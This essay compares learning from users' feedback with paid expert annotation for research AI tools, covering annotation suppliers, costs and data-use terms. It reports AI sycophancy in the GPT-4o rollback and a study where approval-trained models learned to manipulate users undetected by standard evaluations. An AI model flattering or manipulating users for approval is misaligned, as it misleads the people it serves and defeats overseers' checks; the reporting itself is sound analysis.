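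Over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Customers' thanks can't fully explain the drop, because the rate also fell, to 13%, in the runs that learned from true results, and with three runs per condition the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. About three quarters of the true-result lessons came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other tasks. The false thanks had the clearest effect on the airline tasks, where the larger model finished at 35% with true results and 2% with customers' reactions. The smaller model did slightly better with reactions than with true results, perhaps because it had learned from few of them.

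All of these users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop user. In WebShop, the models learned little beyond how to finish a purchase, which is a much simpler skill than summarising a paper. A larger model might also recover better from a few bad lessons. But no model, however capable, can infer from a user's reactions something the user didn't know.

Kongsilp advises trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. The operator of a literature tool could partly follow this advice, because the log shows which citations a user opened. The biologist objected after opening the paper, so her objection would count. A thumbs-up from somebody who opened none of the cited papers would be weak evidence that the report was accurate. Users may also open a paper without reading it, so this filter would still let some uninformed approval through.

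### The GPT‑4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT‑4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, after giving users' ratings more influence on the model's training. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

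OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update that made its model more sycophantic included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

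This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The ratings were probably one of several causes, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the training signal, because they also relied partly on users' approval. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Asking users whether they are pleased can't reveal that a model trained to please them has learned to do so in the wrong way.

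In the simulations of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate users to get it, and standard evaluations could miss this behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar preference in ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave a larger share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that could undermine their grasp of reality, their values or their control over their actions, and to conversations where their view of reality seemed to have become distorted. Ratings were well below average, though, where the conversation had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions. Users may find a misleading answer helpful until they discover the error, and a scientist may respond the same way to an unfaithful summary.

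OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it added that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return. This should help against flattery that people tire of, but less against errors in research summaries, because a scientist who never discovers that a summary was wrong will still believe she has done what she came for. In the Asta data, users returned almost as often after reports that a model had judged poor as after those it had judged good.

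### Signals that don't depend on the reader

Programs can check some research work, and being polite or well written doesn't make an answer more likely to pass. A program can run analysis code and compare the output with a known result, or open a cited paper and look for the passage that is supposed to support a claim. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in its formal language.

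Checking whether a cited source supports a claim can help identify outdated answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examined the citations of models that search the web before they answer. For outdated answers, 27 of 33 citations were unfaithful to their source, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A developer who kept only answers with faithful citations would therefore have kept 99% of the current answers and 18% of the outdated ones.

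These rates can replace the users' approval rates in the invented example. If 30% of answers are right, and the check passes 99% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, then 70% of the answers that pass are right, compared with 49% of those that users approve. The comparison is rough, because it rests on 33 outdated answers and being out of date is one of many ways to be wrong. A citation can also fully support its claim even though the cited paper is wrong.

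The trajectory can supply another signal of this kind. Given identical search results, some models in the study almost always opened a page before answering, while others answered up to 76% of questions from the short extracts in the results. Answers based on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. The tool's log records whether the model opened a page, so a developer can reward that behaviour without asking the user. A model could learn to open pages and ignore them, so it would be safer to combine this reward with a check of the citation.

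Code is easier to test, but a script can run without errors and still perform the wrong analysis. The test is most reliable when the correct output is known in advance, as when a tool repeats a published analysis on the original data. Replication, in which another laboratory repeats the experiment, tests the scientific claim itself. It is slow and expensive, so a developer will have very few replications to train on, and a replication can fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. Replication is also a poor test of the tool's summary of a paper, which can be accurate even if the paper's result doesn't replicate.

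A developer can run most of these checks without any users, so usage data adds less. Users still supply realistic questions, and their objections show where to check. Even vague objections helped in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors. The small model fixed 49% of the errors unaided, 60% when the user said only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the user pointed out the problem, and 81% when the user explained how to fix it.

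The developer can therefore treat an objection as a reason to run a check and base the reward on the result. When the biologist objects that the paper tested only one strain, a program can search the paper's methods section for the organisms used. If it finds a single laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the correction can go into the training data. If it finds twelve species, the developer can discard her objection and keep the original sentence. If no program can check a claim, someone with the biologist's training would have to read the paper.

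## Expert corrections made at work compared with paid expert annotation

When no program can check a claim about antibiotic tolerance, a developer can hire a microbiologist to read the paper. Several firms now supply specialists by the hour, and AI developers spend billions of dollars a year on them. A biologist who objects to a sentence about *E. coli* during her own work does similar work for free, but the developer can't choose what she reads or ask her to check the rest of the report.

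### How paid annotation works

At Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert annotation, software does much of the recruiting. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows an unemployed writer under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV, and the job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing example questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Her managers never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

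Specialists do much the same work on harder questions. In its job listing *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)*, Mercor asks people with experience running business operations to write up a problem from their own work, with the real constraints and numbers and a reference answer. They then grade models' attempts at it and flag recommendations that look fine in a presentation but would stall in practice.

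Experts try to write problems that the current model gets wrong, and this is becoming difficult. In *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, the Swedish business paper Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for the supplier Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT solves them within half an hour.

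#### Grading with a rubric

A rubric is a list of scored criteria for one task. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam for lawyers. For the biologist's question about dormant bacteria, an expert might give 5 points for limiting the ampicillin result to the strain that the study tested, 3 for explaining why the drug spares cells that aren't growing, and 2 for distinguishing dormancy from inherited resistance. The score is

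$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A report that meets the last two criteria but extends the result to all bacteria scores 0.5, and a report that meets all three scores 1.

A model can apply the rubric to any number of new answers, so the expert's hour of work can supply rewards throughout reinforcement learning. The biologist's objection applies to only one sentence in one report, and someone has to turn it into a criterion before a model can use it to score other answers. But a rubric covers only the errors its writer anticipated, so a report could meet all three criteria and still contain a fourth finding that was made up.

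Developers also use rubrics to test models. According to Fortune (2026), contractors help create the tasks and rubrics for Mercor's index of professional work in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. Mercor lists a score of 27.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a newer set of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers. Low scores like this one help explain why developers keep buying expert work.

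#### Checking the work

Suppliers check both the workers and what they produce. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's contractors have to install time-tracking software, partly because some of them had used AI to critique the AI. At Snorkel AI, another supplier, experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and AI does most of the laborious quality control, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Automatic checks cost less, but they may miss the errors that the developer hired experts to find.

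#### Building places to practise

Suppliers have also begun to build RL environments, simulated workplaces in which an agent attempts a task and receives a score. One such supplier is Handshake, which began as a job site for students. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) describes an agent handling an oil and gas task badly. Handshake finds people who have done that job and learns what it involves. It then recreates the files, software and tools they use, and adds tasks and a way to check the results. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, compares this to experts working inside a video game.

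Mercor bought a company called Deeptune for the same purpose. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. A usage log can record which steps an agent took on the biologist's data, but a new model can't repeat the task without her files, her software and a way to score the outcome.

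### Pay, volume and spending

Pay for expert annotation varies widely by field. Mercor gives an average of $90 an hour on its website. Dagens PS found an average of $111 on Mercor's page for experts and reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put it at about $125. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour, according to Mint. In one of the better-paid research listings, Mercor's *Payer & Market Access Expert*, a biotech and pharmaceutical research team offers $175 to $300 an hour for writing and critiquing rubrics about drug-development programmes. The average for AI trainers of all kinds is about $31 an hour.

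Mercor says that roughly 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, 凤凰网 reports. Foody claims that the company's network has more than five million experts, but the weekly figure is more useful. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which would buy about 44,000 hours of work at $90 an hour.

The best public revenue figures come from company statements, leaks and estimates. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites two people familiar with Handshake's finances. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives estimates in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026) and *Mercor*. The table gives annual revenue, usually projected from a shorter period.

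| Supplier | Revenue per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion (October 2026) | Sacra, estimate |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion (date unclear) | Sacra, estimate |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (date unclear) | Sacra, estimate |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion (2026) | The Information |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million (September 2026) | CNA, from the company |

These figures total about $7 billion, though they come from different dates. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a blog post for recruiters, cites a *TIME* investigation for the claim that each major AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people. The suppliers' revenues make that plausible.

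Much of the money spent on expert annotation goes to the workers. According to 虎嗅网, Handshake pays its experts 60% to 70% of its AI revenue, which leaves about $300 million. Sacra estimates about $450 million. A leaked financial document gives firmer figures for Mercor, which had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, Hornstein reports in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. According to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, about 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

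OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the largest collections of user conversations, yet both are Mercor customers. They pay about $180 for an hour of a scientist's time, which suggests that their logs can't do everything hired experts do. This may be partly because contracts bar them from using many of the best logs. But even unrestricted logs would lack reference answers, rubrics and practice environments.

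### Who makes the correction, and who picks the task

When a developer hires an expert through a supplier, the supplier has seen her CV, interviewed her and perhaps checked her background. It can also drop her if reviewers keep rejecting her work. A usage log records the message and the account it came from, possibly with a university email address. A correction such as "The paper tested only one strain" could come from a professor of microbiology or from a student who misread the methods section.

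A CV is a rough guide to expertise, though. The biologist has studied antibiotic tolerance for years, and she objected to the claim because it mattered to her own manuscript. A contractor with a doctorate in microbiology may have studied soil fungi instead. The contractor would understand the paper but might not know that a widely cited result had failed in other strains.

Real users also bring tasks that a developer might not think to commission. Jin and colleagues argue that annotators judge isolated requests in unnatural settings, and that the labelling budget limits the amount of annotated data, while user feedback grows with use. They tested part of this by measuring how varied the requests were in 500 examples each from WildChat and two annotated datasets. The average distance between requests was 0.865 in WildChat, 0.848 in HelpSteer2 and 0.751 in the older HH-RLHF, so real use was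 only slightly more varied than HelpSteer2. WildChat also ranges from fiction to programming, and requests to a literature tool would presumably be much less varied.

Foody gives a stronger argument for data from real work, although his company sells paid expert annotation. He writes that professional work depends on a particular company's practices as well as on how people generally do the task, and that the clearest picture of valuable work is inside companies. Laboratories also have their own protocols, instruments and standards of evidence, which a contractor writing from home would have to invent.

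Paying experts is better when the developer already knows what data is missing. Users of Asta's report-writing tool seldom asked for help interpreting data, so a developer who wanted to train a model to read growth curves would find few examples in its logs. With enough money, the developer could commission a thousand growth-curve problems and specify how many should contain a contaminated sample.

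### What the correction contains

Users stop correcting the tool once they have what they need. In Jin and colleagues' data, follow-up messages with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for the first request in a conversation. A message that short can hold the biologist's objection and her reason, but not a full review of a report. She opened only two of the cited papers, so the developer cannot infer anything about the others from her lack of comment.

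A developer can instruct a contractor to open every citation, mark every unsupported sentence, write the correct version and explain each change. This work can uncover errors that ordinary users would miss and provide evidence that the remaining sentences are right. The developer can also measure how thorough the contractor is by planting known errors in some reports and counting how many she finds. Planting errors in a customer's report would mislead the customer about their own research.

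Contractors, however, have less at stake. A biologist who misses a false sentence may have to correct a published paper, while a contractor may never hear about the mistake. Some errors also come to light only when somebody acts on an answer. A protocol may look sound to an experienced reader but fail in the laboratory because it doesn't keep the enzyme cold. A researcher who runs the experiment for their own work discovers this at no expense to the developer, though the result rarely reaches the log. To find the same error through paid annotation, the developer would have to pay for a laboratory as well as an expert.

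### Rare fields, delay and confidentiality

A developer that advertises for specialists in a rare field may not find enough of them. Dagens PS reports Foody's claim that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in making his service sound scarce, but high pay in specialised fields is consistent with the claim. If only 50 people in the world study a particular parasite, several might use a research tool on their own data even if none wants hourly contract work. Their corrections would be valuable but few, and colleagues might recognise the researcher from the question alone.

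Users react to the current model within minutes, whereas a commissioned problem takes hours to write and longer to check. Mercor keeps one listing open for each field so that it can start projects quickly, but by the time a large dataset is ready, a new model may already solve many of its problems, as Grechuk's experience suggests. Hired experts are faster at finding errors that users would notice only months later, because the developer can ask the experts to look for them immediately.

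Paid annotation also has clearer terms. Contractors write material for the client under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives, and a contract can specify who owns that material. The biologist's correction appears next to a paragraph from her unpublished paper, and permission to use the correction depends on her account and on several companies' contracts. Paid data can still leak. Mercor had a security breach in March 2026, and Meta then suspended its work with the company indefinitely, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor said the effect on customers' and contractors' data was very limited.

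### Sources between the two

In January 2026 *WIRED* reported on documents showing that OpenAI and Handshake had asked paid contractors to upload real files from their past and current jobs. Hills explains in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* that each example pairs the original request from a manager or client with the finished product. Hills says the files were for testing agents, while Outlook Business reports in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* that OpenAI also wanted them for training.

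These files come from real work by people whose background the supplier can check, and each shows a complete result. The person did the job without the model, so the files contain no corrections. They can show what a good answer looks like but not where a model goes wrong. A developer could have a model attempt the same request and compare its output with the expert's, but someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

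Confidentiality is a bigger problem when contractors upload files from their jobs than in ordinary annotation, because an employer or client may own the file and never hear about the upload. OpenAI told contractors to remove private and proprietary information and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Storyboard18 reports that legal experts see a significant intellectual-property risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. For example, a biologist who uploaded a report from an old job might delete every name but leave in an unpublished drug target.

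Developers can also pay annotators to label other people's usage. In Katya's second project for Mercor, she rated conversations between a chatbot and what appeared to be real users, many of them in Malaysia and Vietnam, who were practising English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. This method combines real requests with consistent grading, but the grader has to guess what the user wanted. The method would work less well for the biologist's session unless the grader could follow the science.

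On SciArena, a platform from Ai2, volunteer researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The questions come from people with a reason to ask them, and nobody needs access to a private work session. But the votes are better suited to ranking models than to correcting them, because a vote doesn't identify the faulty sentence or supply a better one, and a researcher may vote without opening the cited papers.

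### Is natural feedback worth as much as hired labels?

The most direct test would train two copies of a model, one on corrections that scientists made during their own work and the other on hired experts' corrections to similar reports. The two datasets would have to match in size or cost, and other experts would judge the models' outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Jin and colleagues contrasted the two sources but didn't run this test with research experts or anyone else. Their reasoning experiment based its simulated objections on annotators' marks, so it doesn't show that real users would object correctly as often as annotators do.

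Ten people also compared the trained models with the original, each on 50 turns of real conversations. They preferred the model trained with users' feedback 72.6% of the time, so the gains weren't only an artifact of using an AI judge. But the study measured how well replies suited users, where natural feedback should have an advantage. An equal-cost comparison on scientific accuracy could easily turn out differently.

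### What 10,000 corrections might cost

Without such an experiment, a developer can at least compare prices. Suppose it wants 10,000 corrections. Each must identify a false or unsupported statement in a research report, explain the error and have passed a check by another expert.

Mercor has advertised contract work at $120 an hour on jobRxiv, a job board for scientists. The developer pays $180 an hour if two thirds of its payment goes to the contractor. If the expert needs an hour to find and correct an error, the checker needs half an hour, and 80% of the corrections pass, each usable correction costs 1.5 × $180 / 0.8 = $337.50, and 10,000 cost about $3.4 million. The total rises to about $7.9 million if the expert needs three hours because she also writes the question, an ideal answer and a rubric.

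For the logs, assume that one session in 200 contains a clear correction by someone who really knows the subject. A language model reads every session at a cost of 2 cents, finds half of these corrections, and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. An expert then spends 20 minutes on each flagged session, which costs $60 at the same rate. The cost of one usable correction is

$$C = v + \frac{c + v(1-s)f}{s\,r}$$

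Here *v* is the cost of checking a flagged session ($60), *c* is the cost of having the model read a session ($0.02), *s* is the share of sessions with an expert correction (0.005), *r* is the share of those corrections that the model finds (0.5), and *f* is the rate of false flags (0.01). This comes to about $307, or $3.1 million for 10,000, which is nearly as much as hiring. The result depends heavily on *s*:

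| Sessions with an expert correction | Sessions to read | Flagged sessions to check | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400,000 | 13,800 | $0.8 million |
| 1 in 200 | 4 million | 49,800 | $3.1 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 40 million | 409,800 | $25.4 million |

In the middle case, having the model read the sessions costs $80,000, and experts' checks account for nearly all the rest. Without these checks, about 80% of the developer's "expert corrections" would be false flags. If a program looked up the cited passages first and settled three quarters of the flagged sessions correctly, the total would fall to about $0.8 million.

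Nobody outside the companies can say which row is realistic. The public Asta data can't be used to find out because it has no user identities and almost no follow-up messages. The calculation also leaves out sessions that the developer isn't allowed to use.

A small operator would be limited by its number of sessions before it was limited by money. At Asta's pace, collecting 4 million sessions would take about nine years, counting every query as a session. The cheaper hired dataset requires 18,750 hours of work. Mercor's contractors together work that many hours in less than half a day, but the dataset would take much longer in practice because few of them are microbiologists.

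The two sets of 10,000 would also differ in content. The logged corrections would mostly cover popular fields and errors users can spot. The paid experts' corrections would cover whatever the developer had asked for, including things no scientist needs.

### Choosing between them

Logs are a better source than paid annotation for learning what scientists ask for, how they like their answers, and where the current model annoys them. Users know their own preferences, so a developer can learn that they want shorter reports without verifying their credentials. But the developer needs data from many users, since one person's taste may not be shared.

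Paid experts are usually the safer choice for factual accuracy in specialist fields, especially for catching errors that a busy reader would miss. They are also the more practical source of reference answers, rubrics and RL environments, because users have no reason to do the deliberate work these require. Logged corrections can be similarly accurate when a tool has many expert users and a program can check most of their corrections.

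A developer with access to both sources can use logs of users' corrections to decide which annotations to buy. If 300 users object that reports generalize from one strain to all bacteria, for example, the developer could hire microbiologists to write 50 new questions that test for this mistake, each with an ideal answer and a rubric. At the three-hour rate above, this work would cost about $39,000, and the training material wouldn't need to include any text from the biologist's unpublished paper.

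## What contracts and the law allow

A developer also needs permission to use the biologist's correction. In most products, that permission depends on her account type and hardly at all on what she wrote.

### Terms by product and plan

The table gives the main terms. The OpenAI entries come from its help pages, including *What if I want to keep my history on*, *Data Controls FAQ* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Most of the entries for Claude and Copilot come from two announcements, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. The Gemini entries are older, because *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues) took them from policies in force in May 2025.

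| Product and plan | Training by default | How to change it | Retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, personal accounts | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone"; Codex has a second setting for working environments | Chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | A rating releases the whole conversation |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu; OpenAI API | No | The organisation can opt in | Depends on the workspace's policy; the API keeps logs to detect abuse | Data the organisation chooses to share |
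| Prism (closes 1 January 2027) | Yes, as for other personal accounts | The user's privacy settings | Logs "for a period"; OpenAI deletes projects after the closure | No private mode |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes | Privacy settings, at any time | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic keeps feedback for five years either way |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education; Claude API | No | Separate commercial terms | Set by those terms | The consumer changes of 2025 don't apply |
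| Gemini, personal accounts (May 2025) | Yes | An opt-out exists, but the policies don't explain it clearly | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers | Three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | "Privacy" settings | No period announced | An opt-out stops only later collection |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | None needed | Set by a data protection agreement | The 2026 change doesn't apply |
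| Elicit, enterprise accounts | No | None needed | – | Listed outside firms handle some data for Elicit |
| Asta | Ai2 publishes queries only from users who agreed | The user's consent | Seven days for uploaded datasets; results stay | Ai2 never trains on uploaded files |

Data from individual accounts is usually open to training unless the person objects, while data from accounts under a business, education or API contract usually isn't. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which consumers have to opt out and paying customers have privacy by default. But some paid plans, including ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+, are also open to training by default. Business customers have an advantage because an organisation negotiates the contract and can refuse to sign it.

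Different terms can apply to the same program, depending on the account. A scientist who writes analysis code with Claude Code is under Anthropic's consumer terms if she uses her own Max subscription, and under its commercial terms if she uses her laboratory's API account.

PostHog's *Training our own AI models* openly explains why a company would want training on by default. PostHog makes analytics software for product teams, not a research tool, but it faced the same decision. It chose to train on data from its US customers unless they opted out, because it expected to have too little data for a useful model otherwise. If a tool has a million users and 5% of them ever change the setting, the operator can use data from 950,000 people with training on by default, but only 50,000 with it off.

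Scientists can't always choose whether they work under personal or business terms. OpenAI opened Prism to people with personal plans who had never belonged to a Business or Enterprise workspace, so they wrote their papers under personal terms. Some asked for a mode in which OpenAI would neither store their text nor let people review it, and OpenAI added the request to its list without giving a date. Those who follow OpenAI's guide and move their projects to Codex should check its separate setting for working environments, "Include environments".

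### How a rating overrides an opt-out

Under OpenAI's feedback exception, a thumbs-down on the claim about *E. coli* can release the biologist's whole conversation for training, including her unpublished paragraph, even if she has opted out. The exception has a practical purpose, because a thumbs-down means little without the rated answer and the question that prompted it. But OpenAI could get most of that context from those two messages, without the rest of the conversation.

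The exception has a practical reason, since a thumbs-down means little without the answer it refers to and the question that prompted it. But OpenAI's terms cover the whole conversation, even though it could get most of that context from the rated answer and the message before it.

Anthropic has a similar rule for storage. After 30 days it deletes the conversations of users who refuse training, but it keeps the feedback they submit for five years. Its model training notice also lets it train on feedback, so a user of either product who has refused training can undo that choice with one click on a rating button. The users most likely to do this are those who report errors, whose judgement a developer would most like to have. The biologist could protect her draft by repeating only the question in a new chat and rating the answer there, though the new answer might not contain the mistake.

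OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, so a user who switches training off today leaves last month's chats available for training. If they delete those chats, OpenAI schedules them for removal within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. During *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep data that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't change which data it trains on.

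OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's settings.

Unless a scientist has opted out, authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may also read her content to improve the models, and OpenAI may send selected portions to outside firms for annotation. A grader like Katya, who rated strangers' conversations for Mercor, could in principle see the biologist's unpublished result. OpenAI limits and logs this access and binds the firms to confidentiality, but it also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, which is hard to avoid when revising a manuscript.

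### Two changes of default

Terms can change during a research project. King and colleagues record that until September 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy limited training on Claude conversations to users who had "explicitly opted in". In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask all consumer users to choose whether to allow training on their conversations. It first gave existing users until 28 September, then extended the deadline to 8 October. Anyone who hadn't chosen by then had to do so to continue using Claude.

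Anthropic describes this change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly true. Users did see a pop-up, which is more than most changes of terms involve. But before the change, users who did nothing were left out of training, and King and colleagues now count Anthropic among the companies that train by default.

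The change covered only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. A 2024 conversation about a thesis, for example, was not covered unless the user later added a message. Deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future training.

Anthropic's five-year retention period is long for this kind of data. By 2030, a model's answers from 2025 will be nearly useless as on-policy data, though the questions and any corrections that a developer can turn into tests will stay useful for longer. Anthropic says the longer period supports model development and safety work.

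On 24 April 2026, GitHub changed its default so that it could train on interaction data from individual Copilot accounts unless the user opted out. Users who had already opted out of the collection of this data for product improvement kept that setting. Both the permission and the opt-out also cover GitHub's affiliates, which are companies in the same corporate family, such as Microsoft. GitHub promised not to give the data to outside model providers for their own training.

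Under GitHub's terms, users keep ownership of their inputs and outputs but grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on both. GitHub doesn't train on code stored in private repositories, where a laboratory might keep unpublished analysis code. But when a scientist works on that code with Copilot, the fragments that the assistant receives as context count as interaction data, and GitHub may train on those. Over months of daily use, the fragments could add up to a large part of the project.

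GitHub's reason for training on Copilot interaction data was that real usage improves its models. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, chief product officer Mario Rodriguez said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in internal tests. He gave no figures in that account. Cursor's Tab model also reached a higher acceptance rate, largely by making fewer suggestions, so GitHub's result alone doesn't show that Copilot writes better code. Microsoft's employees are professional programmers working for the company that owns the tool, and data from the general public may be less useful.

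### What six developers disclose

The study by King and colleagues at Stanford University is the most systematic comparison of these policies. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links and opened new accounts to see what other documents a user would encounter, ending up with 28 documents. They sorted the provisions by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

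The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thin because its written policies didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface that Amazon may review and keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Every company appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

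For researchers, uploaded files matter most, since they may be manuscripts or datasets. Microsoft ruled out training on their contents. The study is inconsistent about OpenAI, because its text lists the company among those that may train on uploads, while its table marks the point as unspecified. OpenAI's current help page on consumer data now includes files in the content it may use, depending on the user's settings. Even privacy researchers had to consult six documents to find out what OpenAI did with chats, and they were still inconsistent about uploads, so an ordinary user has little chance of working out the policy.

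King and colleagues read "may" in a company's policy as "does", arguing that a company is training on the data unless it explicitly rules the practice out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it's weak evidence about any particular chat. A company might reserve the right to train on everything and use only 1% of it, because the rest is repetitive or fails its filters. The study also examined consumer chatbots, not research tools, and the policies have changed since May 2025.

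### The chain from user to model provider

Suppose the biologist's university buys a literature tool from an independent operator, and the tool sends her questions to an OpenAI model. What happens to her session then depends on two contracts, the university's with the operator and the operator's with OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's default since 1 March 2023 has been not to train on API traffic. It keeps logs to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Anthropic exempted API traffic from its 2025 change, including traffic to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

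The opt-in is the weak point. An operator that shares its traffic with OpenAI confirms that it has the necessary permissions, and OpenAI asks it to leave out anything confidential. If the operator had promised the university never to share, it would be breaking that promise, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the confirmation alone. The university could sue the operator, but it has no contract with OpenAI, and by then the biologist's session might already have changed a model's weights.

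The operator may also want to train its own model, as PostHog does. PostHog trains only in-house, anonymises the data first and sends none of it to outside model providers. It excludes customers whose contracts forbid training. For other customers, an administrator in the organisation decides whether to opt out, and those who do lose the features that depend on the new models. PostHog's first target was session replays, which show how people move through a customer's product, so the people whose behaviour ends up in the training data may never have heard of PostHog. A biologist whose library bought her literature tool could be in much the same position.

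#### Clauses against competing models

Model providers' terms also restrict how an operator can train on its logs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and other large providers have similar clauses. These clauses are aimed mainly at distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers.

Such a clause restricts some parts of a usage record more than others. The biologist wrote the question and the objection, while the OpenAI model wrote the faulty sentence and the repaired one. An operator that trained a rival general model to imitate the repaired sentence would be doing what the clause forbids. Training on both sentences with DPO would use two of OpenAI's outputs. The operator could keep OpenAI's text out of the training data by putting the biologist's question to an openly available model and having an expert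 grade the new answer. It is less clear whether a small model that only ranks papers competes with OpenAI, so an operator would want a lawyer's opinion before training one on OpenAI's outputs.

The clauses are also hard to enforce, because a model's weights don't include a record of its training data. OpenAI's best-known complaint relies on an admission by Elon Musk, who, according to OpenAI, conceded under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI describes those terms as similar to xAI's own.

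### When the owner changes

That admission became relevant again when SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited period after a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI used that right on 28 August. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, until 12 November, and said it wouldn't supply future models in the meantime. As reasons, it cited xAI's conduct and that of Twitter, another company Musk had bought, which OpenAI said had broken its contract.

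OpenAI extended the arrangement instead of cutting off access on 12 November. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that the extension had no new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, by then called Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

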